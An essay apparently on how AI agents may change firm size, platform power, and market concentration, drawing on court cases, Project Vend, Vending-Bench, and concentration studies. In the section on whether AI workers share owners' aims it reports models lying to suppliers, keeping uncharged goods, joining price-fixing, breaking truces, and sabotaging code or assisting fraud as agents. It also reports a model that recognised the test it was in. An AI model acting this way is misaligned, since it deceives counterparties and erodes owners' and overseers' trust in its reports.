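Outside the shopping platforms, the company that runs a popular general-purpose agent could gain similar power over specialist suppliers. According to Hydari and Muzaffar, it could do this by building its own version of a supplier's service, telling its agent to try other suppliers first, or watching which services customers use and learning from the results. An open standard such as the Model Context Protocol lets a supplier connect to the agent but doesn't oblige the agent to choose that supplier. OpenAI, for instance, invited outside companies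 to build plugins for ChatGPT in 2023 and later dropped the scheme.

In an agent economy, a small firm with a better product could still be at a disadvantage to a company that already has the customers. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, but General Electric and Siemens were better placed to profit from it because they had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks.

### Amazon and outside agents

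Courts are now deciding how much a platform can restrict other companies' agents. Perplexity, an AI start-up, sells a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025, told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and sued that November under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The judge held that a customer's permission wasn't enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

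The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Smith explained that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon's, so the user "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The court also found Amazon's evidence of security risks and lost goodwill weak. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

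The court limited its ruling to the anti-hacking laws and the facts of this case, so shoppers didn't gain a general right to use their own agents. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon soon relied on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused its request to remove Amazon from the assistant. The next day Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) says the complaint relies on contract law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

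*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complained that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A shop has good reason to want to know when a machine is using a customer's account, but the complaint about personalisation is also about who decides what the customer sees.

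Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, that either kind of agent could win. In his view, the result depends on which agents companies let in and which kinds of access regulators protect. He expects it to be hard to reverse once people are used to one kind.

Even if shoppers win the right to use any agent they like, many will choose one that belongs to another large company. Someone who switches from Amazon's assistant to Muse can compare more shops, but Meta then influences which ones she sees. Running a popular agent wouldn't make either company a giant planner, since independent sellers would still decide what to make and how. But if most of a seller's orders came through one company's agent, that company could put the seller out of business by ranking its products lower. Production could then move to thousands of small firms, with a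 few large companies holding much of the power over them.

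## What still limits the size of an AI-run firm?

Companies buy from each other partly because no company can find and train enough good people to do everything itself. A company run by AI could copy its best engineer or buyer, so it would have less reason to pay another company's profit margin. Competition law might stop it from buying its rivals, but it could still outgrow them. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel nevertheless doubts that one company would inevitably absorb the whole economy, for a reason he takes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*.

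### A fast planner and a slow test

Branwen describes a company as a fast learning process inside a slow one. In the fast process, managers and software can compare plans every hour using internal measures, such as the number of daily users, but these measures may be misleading. A company that sells below cost, for example, may gain users every month until it runs out of money. In the slow process, customers decide whether the company's products are worth more than they cost to make, and a company that keeps losing money goes bankrupt. This test can take decades, but managers can't pass it by changing what they measure.

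A cleverer planner still needs the test, because it may find more ways to score well on a flawed measure. Branwen's example is a group of 30 AI agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in a video game. It is hard to tell from a win or a loss which of a player's many moves were good, so each agent also learned from points it earned during the match. But an agent could earn plenty of points while ignoring its teammates, and its team would lose. DeepMind therefore replaced the weaker agents with copies of the winners, altering, among other things, how much each copy valued different kinds of points.

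The company also mustn't be able to switch the test off. Branwen compares such a test to pain. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build gloves and socks that would warn patients who had lost their sense of pain, for instance to leprosy, when they were hurting themselves. Patients ignored the warnings whenever stopping was inconvenient. When the system gave them electric shocks instead, some turned it off, did the dangerous thing and turned it back on. A head office can similarly ignore or switch off an internal warning, but it can't do that with its bills.

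### What a bankruptcy can teach

Bankruptcy reveals little about which of a company's decisions were bad. A large company makes billions of decisions, and its survival or failure gives one bit of information about all of them. It may have failed because it hired the wrong accountant, spent too little on research or put its headquarters in the wrong city.

Nobody can rerun a company's history to find out which decision made it fail. If an investigator could, and exactly one of a billion decisions was fatal, finding it would take about 30 reruns, each changing half of the remaining suspect decisions. Markets instead let many companies try different things, and good decisions slowly become more common among the survivors.

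An AI-run firm could learn more from each failure by recording every decision with the reasons for it, then trying out alternatives in a simulated market. Branwen gives the example of PILCO, a program that builds a model of its surroundings and plans inside it. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about ten attempts, while standard methods may still struggle after 10,000. But it can't cope with problems much more complex than the pole, and a simulated market helps only if real customers behave like the simulated ones.

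Companies also learn more from the market than whether they survive, because they see their profits, often for each product, long before they go bankrupt. Vertical integration destroys some of this information. Ten independent companies along a production chain have ten profit figures, all based on prices that outsiders pay. If one company owns all ten stages and sells only the finished product, the accounts for the first nine stages are based on internal prices that head office can change.

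Size also delays the outside test. A hypothetical shop with $50,000 in the bank that loses $10,000 a month has to change or close within five months. A hypothetical giant with $100 billion in reserve that loses $5 billion a year can carry on for 20 years. If a government would rescue the giant, it may never fail. Branwen uses the Soviet Union as his example of an economy without the outside test.

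On this argument, a company has a reason to keep trading with outsiders, and society has a reason to want several companies. Neither reason stops a company from growing too large. A badly run giant may stay large for a long time before the test forces it to shrink.

### Why the best companies don't take over

Some companies may be much better than others, but they haven't replaced all the rest. Branwen's explanation is that evolution needs copying as well as variety and selection, and companies can't copy themselves. They consist of people, so a new division may turn out nothing like its parent. Restaurant chains are a partial exception, because they copy whatever they can put in a manual.

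Breeders calculate the gain in each generation by multiplying the survivors' lead over the average by the share of that lead their offspring inherit. The same rule shows how much copying matters for companies. If the companies that survive each round are 10% more efficient than average, the gain in the next round is 10% multiplied by the share of that lead that gets copied.

| Share of the lead that new companies inherit | Gain per round | Gain after ten rounds |
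|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 63% |
| 100% | 10% | 159% |

AI-run firms could move towards the bottom row, because their owners could copy the models, instructions and records exactly. Patel imagines copying whole teams that have worked well together, and sending a hundred copies of a gifted founder into different industries with $100 million each. But the process in the bottom row also requires new differences in every round, so owners would have to alter some copies on purpose. Owners also can't copy factories, licences and customers' trust the way they can copy software.

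Better copying would speed up improvement, but it wouldn't necessarily produce one giant firm. An owner that kept all the copies could enter one industry after another. If the owner licensed them, or rivals built something similar, the same improvements would spread through many separate companies.

A giant firm could also imitate the market, as Patel suggests, by letting its departments compete and giving more money and computing power to those that did best. But head office would decide what counted as doing best, and could rescue a favourite department. Sales to outside customers would be a much less biased test of a department's performance.

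### Claude runs a shop

Some evidence already exists on how well AI can run even a small business. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had Anthropic's model Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the restocking.

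Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

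Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, which used newer models, better tools and an AI boss for Claudius called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

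Even so, weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credited much of this to fixed procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A separate agent for custom clothing also did well, probably because its job didn't overlap with Claudius's. The shop improved when Anthropic put more effort into internal coordination.

By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was telling Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better with the office machine. He has an interest in that view, and friendly office customers are an easy market. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters talked a similar machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt. The San Francisco store had no customers and was losing money fast when SFGate visited.

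AI models have also started businesses that they came up with themselves. In early December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 of them, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes. They had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 were losing money. Most new businesses lose money at first, so this is only weak evidence about how they will do later.

### A simulated year of vending

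Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and restocks. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results from September:

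| Model | Average balance after a year | Cost of running the model for that year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

Keeping track of the business used to be the main difficulty. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model in the original test had runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. These failures didn't cluster around the point where a model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them. The best models now work steadily through the whole simulated year.

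AI models still earn modest profits. The research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as Astra. The best scores have risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, AI would need almost five more years to reach the human figure, though a single much better model could shorten this considerably.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks business sense, since it might run a real shop quite differently. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November 2026. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that it had recognised the test and remembered details of the paper behind it. When a supplier closed down, Fable took it for a trap. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices.

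In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore do very well on general tests and still fall short of what one employer needs.

### Do AI workers share the owner's aims?

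Copies of one model may well share a single aim, as Patel expects, but that aim may not be the owner's. Claudius had nothing to gain from giving discounts, yet the shop lost money just as it would have with a selfish manager. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave the discounts to please customers, because its training had taught it to be helpful.

Giving agents a strict profit target causes a different problem. Under the instructions in Vending-Bench 2, only a model's final bank balance counts. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about its previous distributor's prices, understating them by about a fifth. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for.

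In a version of the vending test where several agents compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces with its rivals. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, so this behaviour can change a lot between model versions.

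Opus 5 was arguably loyal to its owner, since it lied to make money. But a large company has many departments, each with its own target. An agent that invents a price to get a better deal from a supplier might do the same to another department. Head office would then have to check what its agents told each other, which is one of the internal coordination costs that AI staff were supposed to remove.

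Some failures don't serve the owner at all. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. These case studies show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

After the first phase of the shop experiment, Anthropic warned that odd behaviour could have cascading effects if many agents ran on similar models and went wrong for similar reasons. A firm staffed by copies of one model could therefore develop the same fault in every department, though it could also correct every copy at once if it noticed the fault.

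In Williamson's account, one firm can't absorb all the others because some of the promises this would require aren't credible. AI would help with only some of them. A new owner could keep a complete record of how an AI manager treated the machines, so neglect would be easier to prove. But the owner would still control the accounts of the business it had bought and could still interfere whenever it liked, so better staff wouldn't make its promises not to misuse these powers any more credible.

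### Teams that don't talk to each other

Even agents with the right aims have to work together. The high failure rates that Imas and colleagues cite for teams of AI agents come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues. Cemri and colleagues found 14 kinds of failure, which they sorted into poor team design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results.

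In one case, an agent needed to log in to a phone app. Another agent knew that the username had to be a phone number but didn't pass this on, and the supervising agent never asked. After several failed attempts, the supervisor gave up. In another case, a team wrote a chess program, and the agent reviewing it checked that the code would run but not that it followed the rules of chess.

Human offices often make mistakes like these. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't prevent them, because a badly organised team can fail even when its members are excellent. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones are probably much better at asking for missing information. But somebody still has to decide who does what and who checks the work, and that gets harder as the company grows.

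### Limits that better models might not remove

Better models should remove most limits that come from poor work, such as forgotten orders, weak haggling and gullibility. Improvements so far have removed much of the forgetting. Models may also learn to cooperate better, which would matter more for firm size. Other limits depend less on how capable the models are.

One limit is that identical copies make identical mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw one time in ten, all five will miss it only once in 100,000. If five copies have the same blind spot, they will still miss it one time in ten. In Project Vend, Claudius and Cash were both ready to agree on a price for onions months ahead, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. A stronger model might have known the law, but it would have its own blind spots, and people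 might check its work less often.

A company could have models from several developers check each other's work, but it would lose some of the easy communication that makes copies attractive. Separate companies can also share the same errors, because they may all rent the same model.

Distance also causes delay. A signal through optical fibre takes at least 0.17 seconds to travel from London to Sydney and back. To an AI system working 1,000 times faster than a person, that would be like waiting almost three minutes for an answer. Better models can't shorten the trip. A company can avoid the wait by letting local copies of the AI decide for themselves, so delay limits how much head office can decide more than it limits how much the company can own.

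Better models might widen the knowledge gap that Patel expects between shareholders and an AI management. Shareholders would keep the right to replace the management, but they might not know when to use it. They would also face a version of the coal mine problem, in which owning the mine is of little use if nobody can replace the people who run it. If only the current AI understood how the company worked, replacing it could be very expensive.

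Investors who can't follow what a company is doing may demand a higher return. Suppose a merger would save $50 million a year and the combined company would use $4 billion of investors' money. If the company were so hard to understand that investors wanted an extra 1.5 percentage points a year, that would cost $60 million a year, more than the merger would save.

Shareholders could hire their own AI to audit the company's books. That would help if the auditor came from a different developer and had full access to the company's records. But management would know which records the auditor was going to read and might have written most of them.

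## Have superstar firms taken over, and did computing cause it?

In the decades of computerisation before generative AI, the cost of handling information fell enormously and the largest American firms took a growing share of sales. Economists use the term "superstar firms" for highly productive firms that take a large and growing share of their industry's sales. Computing probably helped them, but large firms were already becoming more dominant before computers existed. There is also little evidence that most superstar firms grew by making things they used to buy from other firms.

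### Sales grew faster than payrolls

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used the US government's five-yearly census of businesses to calculate how much of each industry's sales went to its four largest firms. They covered 676 narrow industries in six sectors, mostly from 1982 to 2012. The average share rose in every sector, including by about 14 percentage points in retail and about 6 in manufacturing over the 30 years. "Taken over" would still be too strong for many industries. In services, the top four firms had only 14% of an industry's sales on average.

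The largest firms' share of jobs rose more slowly than their share of sales, so they were selling more per worker. Workers' share of income also fell. Autor and colleagues explain this with a simple formula, in which a firm's labour share (the part of its income that it pays to workers) is

α / *m*.

Here *m* is the firm's markup (its price divided by the cost of making one more unit), and α is the share workers would get if the firm sold at that cost. Suppose α is 0.75. An ordinary firm with a markup of 1.25 pays 60% of its income to workers, and a superstar with a markup of 1.5 pays 50%. If superstars grow from 20% to 60% of the industry, the industry's labour share falls from 58% to 54%, although no firm has changed how it divides its income.

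Something like this happened in American manufacturing. Between 1982 and 2012, the labour share, which is pay and benefits as a share of value added (roughly sales minus bought-in materials), fell by 18.5 percentage points. The labour share of the average surviving firm fell by only 0.2 points. Nearly all of the overall fall came from a shift towards firms with low labour shares, including some whose labour share fell as they grew. The effects of firms closing and opening roughly cancelled out.

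Labour shares also fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, a rise of 10 percentage points in the top four firms' share of sales was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in payroll's share of value added. This is a correlation, but it held in all six sectors and was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as in others.

### A hundred years of rising concentration

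Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, went much further back, using tables of companies by size that American tax authorities have published since 1918. The tables don't identify individual firms, but they show how many fall into each size band and what those firms own or earn, which is enough to estimate the largest firms' share. The table below gives the share of corporate assets owned by the largest 1% of corporations.

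| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |

Sales are less concentrated than assets, but they have also become more concentrated. The top 1% of corporations made 60% of corporate sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018.

The top 1% is a large group, so these figures don't mean that a handful of companies own almost everything. It contained about 58,000 of the roughly 5.8 million US corporations in 2010, up from fewer than 5,000 in 1930. Kwon and colleagues checked that the growing number of small companies wasn't creating the trend, for example by following the top 5,000 businesses instead, and found a similar rise. But the very largest firms matter most to the question of giant planners, and Kwon and colleagues also note that studies of very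 small groups, such as the 20 largest firms in the whole economy, tend to find weaker trends.

The timing counts against the idea that computing started the rise in concentration. Most of the rise in manufacturing came before the 1970s, when few companies had computers, while most of the rise in services and retail came afterwards. Concentration in manufacturing had less room to rise later because the top firms already held 85% of assets, but that doesn't explain why they had gained so much so early.

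A 2021 draft of the same study reported that concentration rose in the industries and periods with heavy investment in research and information technology, though the published abstract omits this finding. If the finding is right, computing may be the latest in a series of technologies that large firms could use better than small ones.

### Do large firms charge more?

Large firms might be winning customers because they are better, or they might be using their size to overcharge. The most famous evidence for overcharging comes from *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), which estimated that the average markup of American listed companies rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median markup didn't change. The average rose because a minority of firms raised their markups sharply and sales moved towards firms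 whose markups were already high.

Nobody can observe marginal cost directly, so they inferred it from company accounts:

markup = θ × sales / cost of goods sold.

Cost of goods sold covers direct costs such as materials and production wages. θ is the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1% more of these inputs. With θ at 0.85, a company that spends $70 on direct costs for every $100 of sales has a markup of 1.21. If it cuts direct costs to $53, its markup rises to 1.60. But if it made that saving by spending more on software, and its accountants record software as overhead, its markup rises without a matching rise in profit.

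Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) later found a more basic problem. The code behind the result left out 27% of the available observations, which the article didn't mention. Most of these came from companies that don't report selling and administrative expenses separately. The formula doesn't need that figure, and the companies without it have included Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS. These companies' markups tended to be lower than average, and the gap widened over time, so leaving them out made the average rise faster.

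With the missing companies restored, the average markup still ended near 1.6, but almost the whole increase came from finance and insurance. That increase is mostly an accounting problem, because the interest a lender earns counts as sales in the data, while the interest it pays usually doesn't count as a direct cost. The estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

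De Loecker and colleagues replied that the new result came entirely from outliers among drug companies. Benkard and colleagues then removed every drug company, and the result hardly changed. They say De Loecker and colleagues had removed only the drug companies with low markups.

Others still think market power has risen. Mastantuno (2024) used a simpler method based on cost accounting and found that markups had risen. Baker and Scott Morton point out that several studies with different weaknesses have reached the same conclusion. But the 61% figure remains doubtful until someone gives a good reason for leaving those companies out.

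Both sides find that sales moved towards high-markup firms. In the corrected data without finance, existing firms' markups fell on average, but the shift in sales more than offset that decline. This fits the superstar account quite well and a general weakening of competition less well.

### Did computing make firms larger?

Thirty years ago, the average American firm was losing employees. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994) tested whether computers were partly responsible. They found that firms shrank in the years after their industry invested in information technology (IT). Coase's theory predicts this if computers mainly make it cheaper to deal with other companies.

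From 2004 to 2013, by contrast, American firms that spent more on IT tended to be larger. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, describe a study of Census Bureau data on a representative sample of firms. On average, an extra $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with two more employees and $1 million more revenue. Firms that spent more on IT also had more sites, in more places and more industries. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, could develop a digital process once and copy it to 4,000 pharmacies.

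Revenue gains were largest for firms that were already large, and among small firms they were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Sales rose by more than headcount, which the paper calls "scale without mass". Labour's share of revenue was 0.1% lower for every 1% more IT spending per worker.

A growing firm can afford more computers, so growth could be causing firms to adopt IT rather than the reverse. To check, the researchers used the share of sedentary workers in each industry. Desk workers are easier to equip with computers, and an industry doesn't become more sedentary just because one of its firms is doing well. The results suggested that IT did cause growth, especially in revenue. They aren't conclusive, because desk-based industries may favour large firms for other reasons. For instance, they often sell products such as designs or advice, which are easy to deliver nationwide.

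The effect is also suspiciously large. A firm with 1,000 workers would spend only $60,000 a year to gain $1 million in sales. Firms that spend more on IT probably also do other things well, such as training staff or reorganising work around the new systems.

The software a company builds for itself may contribute more to industry concentration than the computers it buys. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2020) attributes most of the recent growth in concentration to this proprietary IT and finds that each industry's top four firms benefit most from it. American companies were spending $250 billion a year on such software. Firms that all rented the same AI models wouldn't have this advantage over each other.

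Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, explain why software would help chains in particular. Many new technologies have a high fixed cost but make every site cheaper to run. Suppose a scheduling system costs $10 million a year and saves $100,000 at each clinic. A chain of 20 clinics would lose $8 million a year by adopting it, while a chain of 500 would gain $40 million. Each additional clinic would save another $100,000, which gives the chain a reason to keep opening them.

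In their data, the top firms in services, retail and wholesale grew between 1977 and 2013 by entering more towns, mainly small and medium-sized ones, rather than by employing more people in each. Rossi-Hansberg told Princeton SPIA that McDonald's had expanded this way earlier, but that such expansion was uncommon in most services before the IT revolution. The pattern fits the explanation, but fixed costs other than software, such as national advertising, could also produce it.

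Computers seem to have made firms smaller in one period and larger in another. Both results may be right. Early systems may have mostly helped companies place and track orders with suppliers, while later ones may have helped them run many similar sites. The studies also differ in method, since the first compared industries and the second compared firms.

### Trade, antitrust and mergers

Globalisation could have produced superstar firms without computing, and it probably helped some of them, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Foreign competition makes customers more sensitive to price, which takes sales away from weaker firms. But concentration also rose in retail and wholesale, where imports compete much less directly. Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing industries more exposed to trade lost jobs, but their labour shares didn't fall more than those of other manufacturing industries.

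Another explanation is that American regulators stopped enforcing competition law strictly enough. Autor and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because they found similar trends in Europe, where regulators were tougher on large firms. But their European concentration data are weaker than the American data, because they cover only 2000 to 2012 and countries differ in which firms they include.

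A better reason for doubt is that productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. Companies that had merely escaped competition would have had less reason to improve. Autor and colleagues accept that weak enforcement may matter in some industries, such as healthcare.

Mergers raise concentration immediately, even if they make no one more efficient. In a 2016 study of American manufacturing, Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce found that mergers raised markups, with little sign of higher productivity. Software may also have encouraged mergers, because a chain with good systems can take over a badly run competitor and improve it. This makes it hard to separate the effects of computing and mergers on concentration.

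### Bigger nationally, smaller locally

When a chain enters a town, it can make the national market more concentrated and the local one less so. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

Suppose ten towns of equal size each have two independent clinics that split the local market evenly. A chain then opens a clinic in every town and takes a third of the business, leaving a third for each independent clinic.

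| | Local index | National index |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chain arrives | 5,000 | 500 |
| After it opens in every town | 3,333 | 1,333 |
| After one independent clinic closes in each town | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The last row assumes that the chain and the surviving clinic split each town's patients equally. Patients then have as many choices as at the start, but one company treats half of all patients in the ten towns.

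In 2021, Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter reported that this divergence was common in the United States. Since 1990, concentration had risen nationally but fallen locally. When an industry's top firm opened a new site, local concentration usually fell and was still lower years later. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg also found that local concentration fell in every American city, and fell most in those that had been small.

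Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo disagree with Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter about retail. They used census data on what each shop sold, and found that local concentration rose almost in parallel with national concentration. Most other studies assign each shop to a single industry, so a Walmart that sells groceries counts as a general store and its arrival doesn't affect the figures for supermarkets. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter also relied on a commercial database in which many figures are estimates. Smith and Ocampo's evidence is better for retail, but it doesn't settle what happened in other services, such as clinics and restaurants.

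Narrow product markets show a similar pattern to local ones. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Zhang used surveys of which brands people bought, and found that concentration in these markets had fallen since 1994, even as it rose in broader sectors. This can happen when large companies enter each other's markets, as when a soft drinks company starts selling bottled water.

Measured concentration in manufacturing also depends on whether imports are counted. When Mary Amiti and Sebastian Heise added foreign companies' sales to the census figures, they found that concentration in the whole market stayed about the same between 1992 and 2012, even though it rose among American producers.

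This matters a lot for whether customers are paying too much, but less for whether central direction is spreading. In the clinic example, patients gain a choice when the chain arrives, but one head office runs a clinic in each of the ten towns. Local competition can therefore increase while fewer people make independent decisions about how to run a clinic.

Even nationally, though, the largest employers may not have gained much. An earlier version of Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's study (2019) found no economy-wide rise in concentration. Top firms had become more specialised, and their share of all jobs was roughly stable. Autor and colleagues report that firms with more than 5,000 employees raised their share of jobs from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016. The two findings are compatible, because more firms pass a fixed threshold as the workforce grows. A company that grows from 4,900 workers to 5,100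 adds all 5,100 to the total for large firms.

### Do superstars make more of what they sell?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model predicts that AI will favour central ownership. They cite studies showing rising concentration as early evidence, though they note that these studies don't yet capture transformative AI. Rising concentration is weak evidence for their prediction, because it can occur even while vertical integration falls.

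Suppose a furniture company has sales of $100 million and buys $60 million of parts and services from other companies. It then doubles its sales to $200 million by taking business from competitors, and its outside purchases rise to $140 million. Its market share has doubled, but it is less vertically integrated, because it now spends 70 cents of each dollar of sales on outside parts and services instead of 60.

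Some of the most valuable companies depend heavily on contracts with other firms, even though they would count as superstars on any measure of sales. Nvidia designs AI chips and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them. Apple pays Foxconn and others to assemble its phones.

Census data suggest that this is fairly typical. The largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than 9 by 2012. A firm among the top four in one industry also became less likely to be among the top four in another. Autor and colleagues conclude that companies like Amazon, which keep moving into new industries, are the exception. But these figures include industries unrelated to a firm's main business, so a firm that sold an unrelated hotel chain would lower the average without becoming less vertically integrated.

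The study by Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found that firms that spent more on IT operated in more industries, which seems to suggest the opposite. But it compared firms with each other, while the census figures follow the leading firms over time. IT could have increased the number of industries that firms operated in while something else, such as pressure from investors to specialise, reduced it by more.

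Studies of outsourcing show that some kinds of work have left large companies. Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan found that between 1983 and 2000 the share of American janitors who worked for outside contractors rose from 16% to 22%, and the share of security guards from 40% to 50%. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found that cleaning, catering, security and logistics jobs in Germany also moved to contractors. Workers whose jobs moved earned about 10% to 15% less than similar workers whose jobs stayed. Lower wages may explain much of this outsourcing, so lower transaction costs may not be the only cause.

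Computing has more clearly encouraged outsourcing in manufacturing. Teresa Fort (2017) found that American plants that used electronic networks to coordinate shipments were more likely to pay other companies to do part of their production. A factory that can send precise designs electronically has less need to own the workshop that makes the part, and Fort found a stronger effect in industries where engineers could do this.

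But some important firms have brought more work in-house. Amazon used to depend on UPS and the postal service for most deliveries, and now runs one of the largest delivery networks in the country. Netflix began by licensing other studios' films and later made its own. Nobody has a reliable yearly measure of vertical integration for the whole economy, so the overall direction is uncertain. Repeating Atalay and colleagues' study of shipments with current data would be very useful.

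### The labour share in 2026

The labour share has kept falling. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). The year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. This figure covers the whole economy, so it isn't comparable with the 18.5-point fall in manufacturing.

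Superstar firms are one possible reason for a falling labour share. Companies such as Nvidia earn enormous profits with few employees, so as they grow, the average labour share falls even if it stays the same at every other company. AI may also be replacing workers inside ordinary firms, which would reduce the labour share without making any firm larger.

Part of the fall in the labour share could be due to accounting. Gross domestic income includes the money that companies set aside to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips need replacing often. If workers earn 50 out of a gross income of 100, and companies then build data centres that earn 2 a year, just enough to cover their own wear, income rises to 102. The labour share falls to 49%, even though nobody's pay has fallen and companies have made no extra profit.

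Economists would have to repeat Autor and colleagues' calculation with recent records from individual firms to tell these explanations apart. Autor and colleagues' figures end in 2012, and Kwon and colleagues' in 2018. If superstars are responsible, most of the fall in the labour share since then should come from sales moving to firms with low labour shares. If AI is replacing workers everywhere, the average firm's labour share should have fallen too. In manufacturing, it barely fell between 1982 and 2012.

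## Is AI use so far favouring large firms or small ones?

The best records on superstar firms end before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Newer data show that large companies use AI more than small ones, and that there is a boom in new American businesses, few of which plan to hire anyone. These findings concern adoption and growth. Only a few studies provide evidence on the firm boundary, the division between what firms do in-house and what they buy from others.

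### Who uses AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends 200,000 businesses a survey that asks whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
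| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

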